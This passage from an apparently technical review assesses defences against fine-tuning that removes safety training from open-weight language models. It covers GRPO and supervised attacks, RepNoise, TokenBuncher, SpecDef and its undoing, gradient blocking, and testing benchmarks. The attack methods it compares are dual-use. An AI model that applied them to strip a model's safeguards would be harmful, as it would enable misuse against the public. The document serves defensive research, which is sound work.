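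GRPO produced the most harmful version of every model and barely reduced mathematics performance. With supervised training, the attacker usually had to give up some harmfulness or some mathematical ability. On Qwen2.5-7B, the supervised run that kept the mathematics score at 87.6% gave unsafe answers only 30.0% of the time, while the most harmful supervised run left the score at 49.4%. GRPO kept its advantage on this model when both attacks used LoRA.

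Feng and colleagues also rewrote WMDP questions so that the person asking has an openly malicious purpose. Before the attacks, Qwen2.5-7B got 15.0% right, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it often refused. Supervised attacks raised this to at most 52.1%, and GRPO raised it to 65.3%.

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning. A weaker model wrote the answers in BeaverTails, so supervised training on them partly teaches a stronger model to write worse. Supervised training on well-written harmful answers might reduce the model's abilities less, but such answers are hard to get, and reinforcement learning doesn't need them.

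### Defences built for supervised attacks

Rosati and others tried adversarial reinforcement learning in *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult* (2024). According to Feng and colleagues, it easily got past existing defences in those preliminary experiments.

Feng and colleagues then ran a larger test of RepNoise, CTRAP and their own defence, TokenBuncher. They built each defence with 10,000 unsafe BeaverTails examples, then attacked the defended models with 10,000 other BeaverTails requests, using four reinforcement learning methods for 100 steps each. The ranges in the table below cover the four methods. An early version of the paper gives CTRAP identical scores after the attacks on Qwen2.5-3B and Ministral-8B, probably by mistake, so the table leaves out Ministral.

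| Unsafe answers (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Qwen2.5-3B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 9.3 | 68.4–79.2 | 5.8 | 70.0–79.9 |
| RepNoise | 1.6 | 66.8–84.4 | 1.9 | 66.5–85.0 |
| CTRAP | 0.0 | 60.1–81.8 | 0.0 | 55.6–76.7 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0 | 0.0–1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–1.3 |

RepNoise made almost no difference. CTRAP helped in some runs, at best reducing unsafe answers on the larger model from 70.0% to 55.6%. Unfamiliar data can't explain these failures, because the defence and attack data came from the same source. The 2026 conference version of the paper adds Booster and SEAM to the comparison and concludes that methods designed for supervised attacks do not defend effectively against reinforcement learning.

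RepNoise shows the most direct contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning attacks. On Qwen2.5-3B, the defended model gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time after a supervised attack and 76.7% after GRPO. A developer who ran only the supervised test would have concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly. But it is doubtful that the defence worked even there, because the model had given unsafe answers 1.6% of the time before the supervised attack, and harmful training apparently made it slightly safer. The training may simply have damaged the model's writing, as it did in some of the RepNoise team's own tests.

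### How TokenBuncher works

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so it has no effect on a model that gives the same refusal every time. TokenBuncher therefore tries to make the model's answers to harmful requests as predictable (low-entropy) as possible.

Take a model that complies with a request with probability q and otherwise refuses. Let z be the difference between the two internal scores, or logits, that determine q. Training on a compliant answer that the attacker supplies pushes z up by an amount proportional to 1 − q. With a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, reinforcement learning pushes it up on average by an amount proportional to

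q(1 − q)

If the probability of a compliant answer, q, is 0.5, the supervised signal is 0.5 and the reinforcement signal is 0.25. If q is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the reinforcement signal is a hundred times weaker. At that probability, a group of four answers would contain a compliant one only about 4% of the time.

Feng and colleagues prove a more general result. If H is the average entropy of the model's answers, the size of the reinforcement gradient is at most C√H for some constant C. The proof assumes that the model has changed little since training began, so it applies to early training. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee small steps, because AdamW rescales gradients. The scarcity of compliant answers probably protects the model more than the size of the gradient does.

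The first version of the defence lowered entropy directly on a set of harmful requests. After an attacker trained the defended Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, it still gave unsafe answers 42.5% of the time, because the low entropy did not carry over to all of the attacker's requests, and a few harmful answers were enough to get training started. TokenBuncher instead uses reinforcement learning for the defence too. The model writes several answers to each request and is rewarded for lower entropy on harmful requests and for staying close to its original behaviour on harmless ones.

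TokenBuncher's second component, the Token Noiser, adds small random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens when the model responds to a harmful request. The noise has little effect while the refusal dominates. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal amplifies the noise and the model starts to write nonsense, so TokenBuncher is partly a self-destruction defence.

The noise was essential to the defence. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B gave few unsafe answers after GRPO but still got 46.7% of the malicious WMDP questions right, compared with 8.0% with the noise. When the attacker also rewarded high entropy to counteract the defence, the rate of unsafe answers was 71.9% without the noise and 1.6% with it. The noise also left the attacker with a less capable model in general. After ordinary GRPO, the fully defended model scored 68.8% in mathematics, compared with 89.0% for the version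 without noise.

Before any attack, TokenBuncher lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score only slightly, from 89.4% to 87.6%, while RepNoise lowered it to 77.0% and CTRAP to 60.2%. The 3B model defended with TokenBuncher also learned one harmless task through supervised training and another through reinforcement learning about as well as the original model did, and it still resisted harmful reinforcement learning afterwards.

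TokenBuncher's protection lasted for 500 steps, the longest attack the researchers tried. It also held against new questions from SORRY-Bench, including misspelt and slang versions, but not fully when the requests used role-play or invented scenarios. Adding a tenth of that data to the defence's training fixed the problem. As with TAR's patch, this is little evidence that the defence would hold on other unfamiliar data.

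### TokenBuncher under supervised fine-tuning

The two-answer example suggests that low entropy alone should not stop a supervised attack, because the attacker supplies the compliant answer that the model would almost never write itself. The supervised push towards that answer is strongest when the model is most certain of its refusal. Any protection against supervised attacks would therefore have to come mainly from the Token Noiser.

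In one test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on harmful answers for up to 2,000 steps and then applied 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They report that the model lost some of its basic abilities as it became harmful again. When they added SEAM's self-destruction term to the defence, even a little supervised training substantially damaged the model. They acknowledge that an attacker using supervised training can still restore a harmful tone, though the model becomes less capable.

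One team combined TokenBuncher with RepNoise on Qwen2.5-3B. The rate of unsafe answers stayed at 0.6% after a supervised attack and 1.6% when reinforcement learning followed it. But RepNoise alone held the rate to 1.0% under the supervised attack, so the result mainly indicates that the two defences don't interfere with each other. An open-weight developer would need protection against both kinds of training, and the evidence for any combined defence comes from the team that built it.

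Defending against supervised fine-tuning might conflict with defending against reinforcement learning. TAR trains a model so that its entropy on hazardous text stays high after a supervised attack, whereas TokenBuncher keeps entropy low on answers to harmful requests. The texts and stages of training differ, so one model might manage both, but Feng and colleagues did not include TAR in their comparison.

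### Other defences against harmful reinforcement learning

Reward Neutralization, the defence in *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025), also tries to leave the attacker with nothing to reward. It trains the model to refuse very briefly and without explanation, so that every answer earns about the same low score. Cao built it separately for biochemical hazards and cybercrime, then attacked three models with GRPO for 200 steps. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 10, the undefended models ended between 7.3 and 9.0, and the defended ones between 0.0 and 2.0.

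The scores come from the same kind of grader that supplied the attacker's rewards, so the undefended models may partly have learned to write text that it scores highly. In one example from late in an attack, an undefended model mostly repeats phrases about unstable chemicals, and the defended model's refusal has also become nonsense. Cao did not test the defence against supervised fine-tuning.

Providers of fine-tuning services also face this problem. OpenAI has offered reinforcement fine-tuning since December 2024, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues. Some services let the customer supply the reward function, and *Bait* used one of them to remove a model's safeguards for about $20. Its defence mixes some deliberately harmful answers with the model's own before the customer's reward function scores them. If the harmful answers score at least as well on average as the model's own,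 the provider reverses the rewards.

In the main test of *Bait*, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a harmfulness score out of 100 rose from 6.8 to 28.6 without the defence and stayed at 6.8 with it. The defended model's score stayed about as low when the attacker used two other harmful datasets. Protection was less dependable when the customer's legitimate task was harder. In a simulated shopping task, the defended model averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of 14.0 across three seeds. Like SafeHold, *Bait* can't protect a downloaded model.

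In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that defences built against fine-tuning also remain weak against changes that involve no training.

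## Whether mathematical guarantees can cover untested methods

Testing a defence gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst attack could be. A theorem covers every fine-tuning run that meets its assumptions, including runs nobody has tried. How useful it is depends on how many of the attacker's options meet those assumptions.

Most existing theorems concern the speed of training. The developer tries to shape the loss on the harmful task so that any gradient-based method makes slow progress and the attacker runs out of time or money.

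### Curvature and the condition number

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the one-weight loss kx²/2 used earlier to explain TAR's early gradients, the curvature is k. A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian records them all. Its condition number is

κ = σ_max / σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values. For a bowl-shaped loss, these are the curvatures in the steepest and flattest directions.

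Take the loss (100x² + y²)/2, which has curvatures 100 and 1 and therefore a condition number of 100. With a step size of 0.01, one step of plain gradient descent gives

x → (1 − 0.01 × 100)x = 0
y → (1 − 0.01 × 1)y = 0.99y

The error in x disappears at once, but the error in y shrinks by only 1% a step, so 37% of it is left after 100 steps. A much larger step size won't help, because above 0.02 the error in x grows with every step.

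An optimiser that divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction removes the delay and brings both errors to zero in one step. A guarantee based on the condition number therefore holds for only some optimisers, and an attacker can use one it does not cover.

AdamW falls somewhere in between because it rescales each weight separately. This can help when the steep and flat directions each involve only one weight, as they do here. But if the loss is steep when x and y rise together and flat when one rises as the other falls, each weight on its own has a curvature of 50.5. Rescaling by those curvatures then scales both weights equally, so the delay remains.

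### Guarantees for linear models

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse a very simple model. It turns an input x into features xᵀθ, where θ is a square matrix. The attacker leaves θ frozen and trains a linear layer on the features, using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss. The Hessian of the attacker's loss is

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

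and X contains the attacker's inputs, one per row. Write w_t for the attacker's weights after t steps and w* for the best possible weights. With a suitable step size, a classical result gives

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

When κ is large, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the bound falls slowly. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if θ makes κ much larger on the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, does not increase κ on the permitted task, and keeps performance there about as good as before.

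Their main theorems are about how the developer builds such a model. They define a penalty that falls as the gap between the Hessian's average squared singular value and its smallest one widens. If the smallest singular value is unique and the step size is small enough, each update on this penalty is guaranteed to raise κ for the harmful task. A second penalty is guaranteed to lower κ for the permitted task under similar conditions. The proofs treat each penalty separately, but the developer has to apply both at once, together with the ordinary training loss. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold when these are combined.

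Success also depends on the data. If the harmful and permitted inputs vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no θ can make one task slow and the other fast. An attacker with different inputs would also have a different K, so the developer's calculation would no longer apply.

This analysis does not cover full fine-tuning or LoRA if they change θ. Even with θ frozen, the bound covers only attackers who use gradient steps. The attacker's problem is ordinary linear regression, which software can solve exactly without them.

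The first experiments closely match the theory. On house-price data, the method raised κ by a factor of 18.9 on the harmful task, predicting sale prices. On the permitted task, predicting lot sizes, κ fell to about a twentieth of its original value. The method also succeeded on all 90 pairs of tasks in which one handwritten digit was permitted and another forbidden.

Zheng and colleagues then tried two deep image classifiers, which the theorems do not cover. The attacker still trained only a linear layer on frozen features, this time to recognise car models. The method raised κ by a factor of 2.4 for ResNet18 and 7.9 for a vision transformer. The classical bound on training steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, so the increase for ResNet18 would be a modest delay. ResNet18 also lost about six points of accuracy on its original task, though the transformer's accuracy rose slightly.

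### Why a slow bound does not guarantee slow training

The classical result only sets an upper bound on the attacker's error after t steps, so the error can fall much faster than the bound. In the two-weight example, an attacker who starts with an error only in x finishes in one step, although κ is 100. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection in general form and calls a large condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

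The paper therefore proves a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss. It has the form

remaining loss ≥ A × (initial loss) − B

with both losses measured above the lowest achievable value. A is close to 1 when κ is large, and B is a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the attacker's path. To keep the bound high, the developer needs a large κ and small gradients. If the gradients are large, B can exceed the first term, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

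This is a better kind of guarantee because it limits the attacker's progress directly. But the proof assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in every direction at every point, and language models don't meet that condition. The bound also depends on gradients along the whole training path, not only near the released weights.

BECON, the paper's defence based on this theory, lowers harmful gradients near the released weights and raises an estimate of κ. The paper reports that BECON resisted attacks on open weights with varied training settings. This is useful empirical evidence, but the theorem doesn't apply to the models tested.

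Researchers disagree somewhat about whether flatness helps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, argue that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to work, because an attacker can then use a larger learning rate. BECON addresses this by keeping other directions steep, so that a larger learning rate destabilises training. The two-weight example supports both sides, as progress in y is slow only because x limits the step size.

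### Deep networks

Rosati and colleagues go further with deep networks. They concentrate on the largest curvature, because it limits the learning rate for the whole model. Their central theorem sets a floor under it:

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × c₁ × c₂

B is one of the model's weight matrices, and σ₁(B), its largest singular value, is the most it can stretch an input. A and C are the other factors in the relevant part of the Hessian, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C. The numbers c₁ and c₂, between 0 and 1, measure how well the three matrices line up. If none of the other terms is zero, a developer can make the lower bound as high as they like by raising σ₁(B).

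The defence, SpecDef, does this without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Suppose, for example, that a model computes abx, with a and b both equal to 1. Changing a to 0.001 and b to 1,000 leaves the output the same. But for a squared-error loss at x = 1, the curvature with respect to a is b², which has risen from 1 to 1,000,000. Plain gradient descent now needs a learning rate below about 0.000002. At that rate, a weight elsewhere in the model with a curvature of 1 would need about 350,000 steps to halve its error.

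This stops harmless training too. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented the idea as a lock on all further training and compared it to digital rights management, where the law can forbid people from circumventing a technical lock. SpecDef meets the stability condition for immunization, since general test scores barely changed, but it fails the optional trainability condition.

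The lower bound on the curvature is guaranteed, but it implies less about training time than it seems to. Rosati and colleagues link the two with standard formulas in which the number of steps rises with the largest curvature. Those formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack may need far fewer, so the objection to the classical bound applies here as well.

### SpecDef in experiments

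Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef with several multipliers. They stopped each run when the model scored above 0.6 on the harmful task or its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. They counted doubled perplexity as a success for the defence. The table shows the average final score and number of steps over three seeds, at the lowest learning rate in each test. One asterisk means perplexity doubled in at least one run, and two mean it doubled in all of them.

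| Attack | No SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, Llama with 8 billion weights | 0.62 after 120 steps | 0.42 after 176* | 0.20 after 13** | 0.22 after 10** |
| BeaverTails, Llama with 8 billion weights | 0.62 after 293 | 0.67 after 33* | 0.62 after 13* | 0.04 after 10** |
| LoRA, gpt-oss with 20 billion weights | 0.61 after 580 | 0.67 after 16* | 0.26 after 10** | – |

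Every run at high multipliers ended in collapse, but at lower ones SpecDef could make the attack faster. With a multiplier of 1,000, the BeaverTails attack reached a higher average score in about a ninth of the steps. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up learning until they are large enough to destabilise it. The multiplier needed varies with the task and the theorem doesn't specify it, so developers still have to find it by testing.

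The stopping rule also leaves some doubt about the collapses. A model whose perplexity has doubled is worse but may still be usable, and the experiment doesn't show whether further training would have repaired it.

LoRA attacks failed at the higher multiplier, and SpecDef also resisted LoRA on an image generator. After LoRA training on sexual images, an unprotected model produced nudity in 119 of 205 test images on average, one protected by IMMA in 62, and one protected by SpecDef in none. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them, because it concerns curvature over the full weight space and LoRA can move through only a small part of it. High curvature somewhere in the full space doesn't guarantee high curvature in that part. In the two-weight example, someone who can change only y faces a curvature of 1 and can remove the error in one step.

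The tests also included three optimisers that correct for curvature: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. All three failed when the multiplier was high enough. Sophia collapsed at 1,000 and AdaHessian at 10,000, while Muon collapsed in every run only at 100,000.

Correcting for curvature removed the delay completely in the two-weight example, but the curvature in that example is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so a correction calculated at one point may be wrong a step later. SpecDef can make the curvature change faster. When Rosati and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a tiny network, they also found that most of the added curvature involved pairs of weights, which methods that correct each weight separately don't account for.

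### What an attacker who knows the defence can do

Rosati and colleagues then prove a limit on their own approach. They first show that a developer has to add the extra curvature through the weight matrices. In a feed-forward network with bounded inputs, and activation functions with bounded slopes and curvatures, nothing else can raise the largest curvature without limit. They argue that this also holds for common modern architectures under mild further assumptions.

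The second theorem concerns an attacker who knows that the developer has inflated the singular values. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. For any whole number k, there is a larger network that gives the same outputs and whose largest singular value is at most

M^(1/k)

It needs at most (k − 1)n extra layers. If M is 1,000,000, a network at most twice as deep reduces M to 1,000, and one at most three times as deep reduces it to 100.

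The attacker's work therefore grows with the logarithm of the developer's effort. If the developer squares M, the attacker only has to double k to get back to the same value. The attack still takes work, but the theorem shows that a defence of this type cannot make it impractical just by using larger numbers.

The measured computing power needed to undo SpecDef was small. In a language model with 360 million weights, undoing it on every layer took about four times as many weights at a multiplier of 100,000 and ten times as many at 10 million. At 10 million, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Without SpecDef, ten steps had been enough to remove the model's refusals. The researchers had only enough computing power to demonstrate the result on one layer of the larger Llama model.

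SpecDef may still be useful against accidents, such as a customer removing safeguards without meaning to. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this from security against a determined attacker, which they conclude cannot be guaranteed by controlling training speed.

### Whether the limit applies to earlier defences

The limit does not directly cover defences such as TAR and RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues found that the weight matrices of several defended models had singular values much like those of the original model, so these defences don't slow training by inflating the weights. The researchers suspect that the defences instead make the loss flat in directions that matter for the harmful data, which would be easier to undo.

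Their tests give little reason to expect a better guarantee from these methods. They fully fine-tuned ten earlier defended models on WMDP biology questions and tested them on held-out questions. Every model passed 60% accuracy at at least one of the five learning rates. TAR stayed at about 31% for 510 steps at the lowest rate but passed 60% after an average of 66 steps at the highest.

A model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had withstood 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, scored above 60% after 126 steps of training on questions. Part of that gain may come from learning patterns in the answer options rather than biology. Even so, the protection appeared to last much longer against training on papers than against training on questions.

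The choice of optimiser also mattered. Sophia brought the TAR model above 60% in 86 steps at its lowest learning rate, while AdaHessian ruined the same model at all three learning rates before it could relearn the biology.

### Blocking gradients completely

A defence could escape the limit on training speed by giving harmful examples no gradient at all. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose a layer that does this for chosen inputs. Let the row vector h be the model's activations for one token, and let W be a fixed matrix. The layer computes

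O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

The expression in brackets is a single number. Every term in the gradient that passes back through the layer contains hW or hWᵀ. The developer builds W so that both are zero for a set of harmful examples, so those examples produce no gradient in the earlier layers.

Suppose h is (a, b) and W keeps only the second number. The output is then (ab², b³), and all its first derivatives are zero when b is zero. If every harmful example had b = 0, none could train the earlier layers, but a new harmful example with b = 1 would train those layers normally.

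In the exact case, the output is also zero, which would leave the rest of the model without usable input. Huang and colleagues use an approximation in which a gate blocks the gradient when hW is small enough relative to h, and another component restores the model's normal output. They choose the threshold using harmful data they already have, so that the gate also blocks gradients from similar examples.

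As long as the gate blocks an example, the argument holds for deep models, for both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the earlier layers, and for any optimiser, because the example contributes nothing to training in any of these cases. This is the broadest coverage of training methods among these results, but it depends on the attacker's data resembling the developer's.

The guarantee also depends on the gate staying in place. Huang and colleagues assume a release in which most weights are open but the attacker cannot easily delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part. They suggest that encryption or other hardening could achieve this, but they test only the blocking, not the hardening. An ordinary open-weight release offers no such protection.

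Their experiments cover small-scale supervised fine-tuning, with around 100 harmful examples and one processor. In six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate stayed close to its level before fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, blocking harmful examples interfered more with harmless training. They claim no protection against other kinds of training after release.

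## How much testing a claim of resistance needs

The theorems in the previous section don't cover most of what a person with the weights can do, so developers have to rely on tests. Before claiming that a model resists unwanted fine-tuning, a developer has to decide which fine-tuning runs to try and how many.

### A standard set of attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every model against the same nine attacks. Two imitate accidents by training on ordinary book text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. Three train on harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA, and one with full fine-tuning on a French translation. Another three, called jailbreak-tuning, use LoRA on harmful examples with a fixed phrase or pretext added. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises numerical values that enter the model alongside the prompt.

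For eight of these attacks, search software ran forty trials on each model, varying the learning rate, length, schedule, prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The ninth takes seven or eight times as much computing as the others, so it ran with one fixed configuration. That makes 321 configurations per model.

The researchers discarded trials that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest. In its worst case, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. The strongest attack, a form of jailbreak-tuning, averaged 0.84 across the models and was the most harmful attack on 14 of them. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so the choice between these two hardly mattered once the search had found good settings for each. This fits the earlier evidence that weak LoRA results are often due to a badly tuned attack.

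Smaller tests on larger models gave similar results. With thirty trials of a LoRA attack, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama-3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

TamperBench covers training settings much better than it covers data. All six malicious training attacks used the same optimiser and drew on the same 1,350 harmful examples, in translation or with added phrases. None used preference training or reinforcement learning. A defence that blocked only text resembling these examples could do well on the benchmark, just as RepNoise did well on BeaverTails.

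A side experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that more varied data would be a better use of computing than more optimisers. They compared three versions of a LoRA search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials each. Adding two optimisers did not produce a stronger attack, but increasing the harmful data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. However, that model had no special defence, and the optimiser can matter more on a defended one, as it did when the Sophia optimiser quickly restored the TAR model's biology knowledge.

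The published worst cases may also understate how harmful the models can become. The software searched for the highest harmfulness without regard to general ability, and the researchers applied the 10% limit afterwards. A search that also aimed to preserve general ability could find more harmful models within the limit.

### Strong and weak attacks on the same defence

The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had published. Most ended up about as harmful as the ordinary model. TAR did best. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, and it refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Part of this gap came from answers that gave no option letter. TAR's score rose to 24%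 when a language model graded the full responses instead, so most of the gap reflected a real loss of capability.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with seven or eight billion weights:

| Rebuilt defence | What it does before release |
|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces what one simulated harmful step achieves |
| TAR | Trains against longer simulated attacks |
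| SDD | Trains irrelevant answers to harmful requests |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs activations in the layers most relevant to safety |
| CRL | Groups the activations on harmful prompts together |
| CTRL | Rewrites training text to make it more predictable |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons tied to refusals |

None of the seven defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On the two models with safety training, Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the level without a defence. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

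A defence can also fail because it was copied incorrectly, so the researchers first tested most of their versions in easier conditions. Booster reduced harmfulness after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, and CTRL reduced it from 0.58 to 0.37 on a newer Llama model. These two copies clearly had some effect, but the harder attacks overcame them. RSN-Tune showed no benefit even in its own team's code, so its failure in the sweep adds little evidence about the harder attacks.

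Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They searched for the strongest version of this weak attack on each undefended model, then tuned the settings of Booster and a simplified TAR to resist it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned models.

Under the weak attack, tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR, which simulates one training step instead of 64, cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the strong LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every configuration, tuned or not.

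A paper that included only the weak test on Qwen3-8B could accurately report that Booster removed seven-eighths of the harm. That result might reassure a company running a fine-tuning service, but it would badly mislead a developer about to publish the weights.

### Scoring the whole run

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack cannot show whether the safeguards failed at step 50 or step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model every 100 steps and combine the results into one number. Let S(t) be the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong at step t, and C(t) its average accuracy on three general tests. For a run of T steps, the score is

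(1/T) ∫ S(t) C(t) dt

with the integral running from 0 to T. The paper leaves out the division by T, but its published scores imply it.

Suppose two models start with S at 0.75, the level of guessing, and end with S at 0.35, while C stays at 0.6. The product of S and C falls from 0.45 to 0.21 when the safeguards fail. If the first model's safeguards fail at step 400 of a 500-step run and the second's fail at step 50, the models score 0.40 and 0.23 respectively, although a test at the end of the run would rate them equally.

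An attacker who has the resources for the full run gets the same result from both models. The higher score could hide this, but a cost curve like the one described earlier would show it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models after full fine-tuning on four kinds of data. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against fine-tuning, scored highest, at 0.358. A version of Llama 3 defended by latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations while teaching it to behave well, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended comparison model, Llama 3.1. Changing only the batch size moved the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022, so the defended model's lead of 0.005 is not evidence that the defence helped. Each accuracy also comes from only 100 questions, which gives it a standard error of up to five percentage points.

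TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. TAR's safety score averaged 0.917, which means the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would have got 25% right, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The missing option letters in TamperBench support this explanation.

The two benchmarks also score the loss of a model's general ability differently. TamperBench counts an attack as failed if it destroys general ability, so a model that self-destructs is scored as resistant. TamperTest lowers the score for any loss of ability, whatever the cause. TamperBench's approach suits a developer worried about criminals. TamperTest's approach accounts for harm to honest users, but it would rank a defence that deliberately makes the model self-destruct below no defence at all if the loss of ability were large enough.

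All of the main TamperTest attacks used full fine-tuning at one learning rate. The rankings were stable across the four datasets, but the benchmark did not search for the most effective settings against each model. TAR's history suggests that such a search could change the rankings.

### The cost of trying everything

A developer could try to avoid these gaps by testing every combination of a few choices. Even a modest grid quickly becomes large. With three training methods, four learning rates, three schedules, four datasets, three lengths and five seeds, it takes

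3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 2,160 runs

At an hour per run, one processor would need 90 days to finish the grid's 2,160 runs. TAR's developers also varied the optimiser and the batch size. Testing four optimisers and three batch sizes would multiply the grid by twelve, to 25,920 runs, which would take almost three years. Repeating the runs on an undefended model for comparison would double the total.

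Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive". At $20 per run, in line with their estimate of an attack's cost, the smaller grid would cost $43,200 for one model. A large company could pay that, but a university team comparing six defences on four models would need more than $1 million.

The grid would still miss most of what attackers could do. Four learning rates leave wide gaps, and four datasets are a tiny sample of the text an attacker might train on. TAR held in some of its original tests but failed under a schedule its developers had not tried. If the grid's three methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA and adapters, it would also omit reinforcement learning.

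Casper and colleagues observe that researchers don't yet know in general which attack configurations a test needs and which are redundant. Knowing more about this would let testers do fewer runs. If two learning rates always led to the same conclusion about a defence, for example, a tester could drop one.

### What forty clean trials would prove

Random sampling replaces a complete grid with a statement about probability. The tester defines the range of settings, draws combinations at random and counts the successful attacks. Suppose a fraction p of the combinations would succeed. The chance that n independent trials all miss them is

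(1 − p)ⁿ

If forty trials all fail, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

After forty clean trials, up to 7.2% of the settings could therefore still succeed. If the true share were that high, an attacker choosing settings at random would have about a 53% chance of succeeding within ten tries. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean trials, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

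This limit on the share of attack settings that work doesn't strictly apply to TamperBench, because its software uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. A guided search like this will usually find a successful attack sooner than random draws would, but when it finds none, the formula doesn't give a valid limit. A tester who wants both a faster search and a valid limit could run a guided search first and then a separate set of random trials.

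The percentage also depends on how the tester draws the settings. If most of the range is learning rates too low to teach the model anything, a defence can fail at every sensible rate and still have a small p. Attackers start with settings that work on similar models rather than choosing evenly from the tester's range, so their chance of success could be far higher than 7.2%.

Sampling provides no evidence about methods that the tester leaves out. Forty clean LoRA trials, for example, put no limit on how often reinforcement learning could succeed. Spreading the forty trials evenly over eight methods would cover more methods but leave only five trials for each. After five clean trials, up to 45% of a method's settings could still succeed. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to accept a weaker claim about each method in order to cover more of them.

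A tester can account for random seeds without running five times as many trials. If every trial draws a new seed along with its other settings, p includes the variation between seeds. The tester can then repeat the few strongest attacks with more seeds to find out how reliable they are.

### A testing protocol

The evidence so far supports a testing procedure, although no single paper sets out all of it. Some steps follow published advice, and others are inferences from tests that went wrong.

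The developer should first hold back whole families of attack while building the defence. Attacks that differ only in seed or batch size are too similar to the ones simulated in training. If the defence trains against full fine-tuning, then LoRA, reinforcement learning and at least one dataset from an unrelated source should appear only in the final tests. Casper and colleagues note that existing defences train against a narrow class of attacks, and they propose more variety during training. The advice to withhold whole families is an inference from cases such as RepNoise, which passed a supervised test and then failed against reinforcement learning. The two recommendations conflict because each family added to training leaves one fewer for the final test.

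Before attacking the defended model, the tester should confirm that each attack works on an undefended one. This too is an inference, mainly from the low-rate LoRA test in which even ordinary safety training appeared to resist. TamperBench's weak-attack experiment is a practical example, since it began with a search for the strongest settings on an undefended model. The undefended model should have the same original weights as the defended one and, as far as possible, the same ordinary safety training. Otherwise the test also measures differences between the models that have nothing to do with the defence.

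Testers then have to search for settings again on the defended model. A defence can change which learning rate works best, so the best attack on an ordinary model may work poorly on the defended one. Qi and colleagues advise testers to search extensively among all the tools the attacker may use under the claim, and TamperBench runs a new search for each pair of model and attack.

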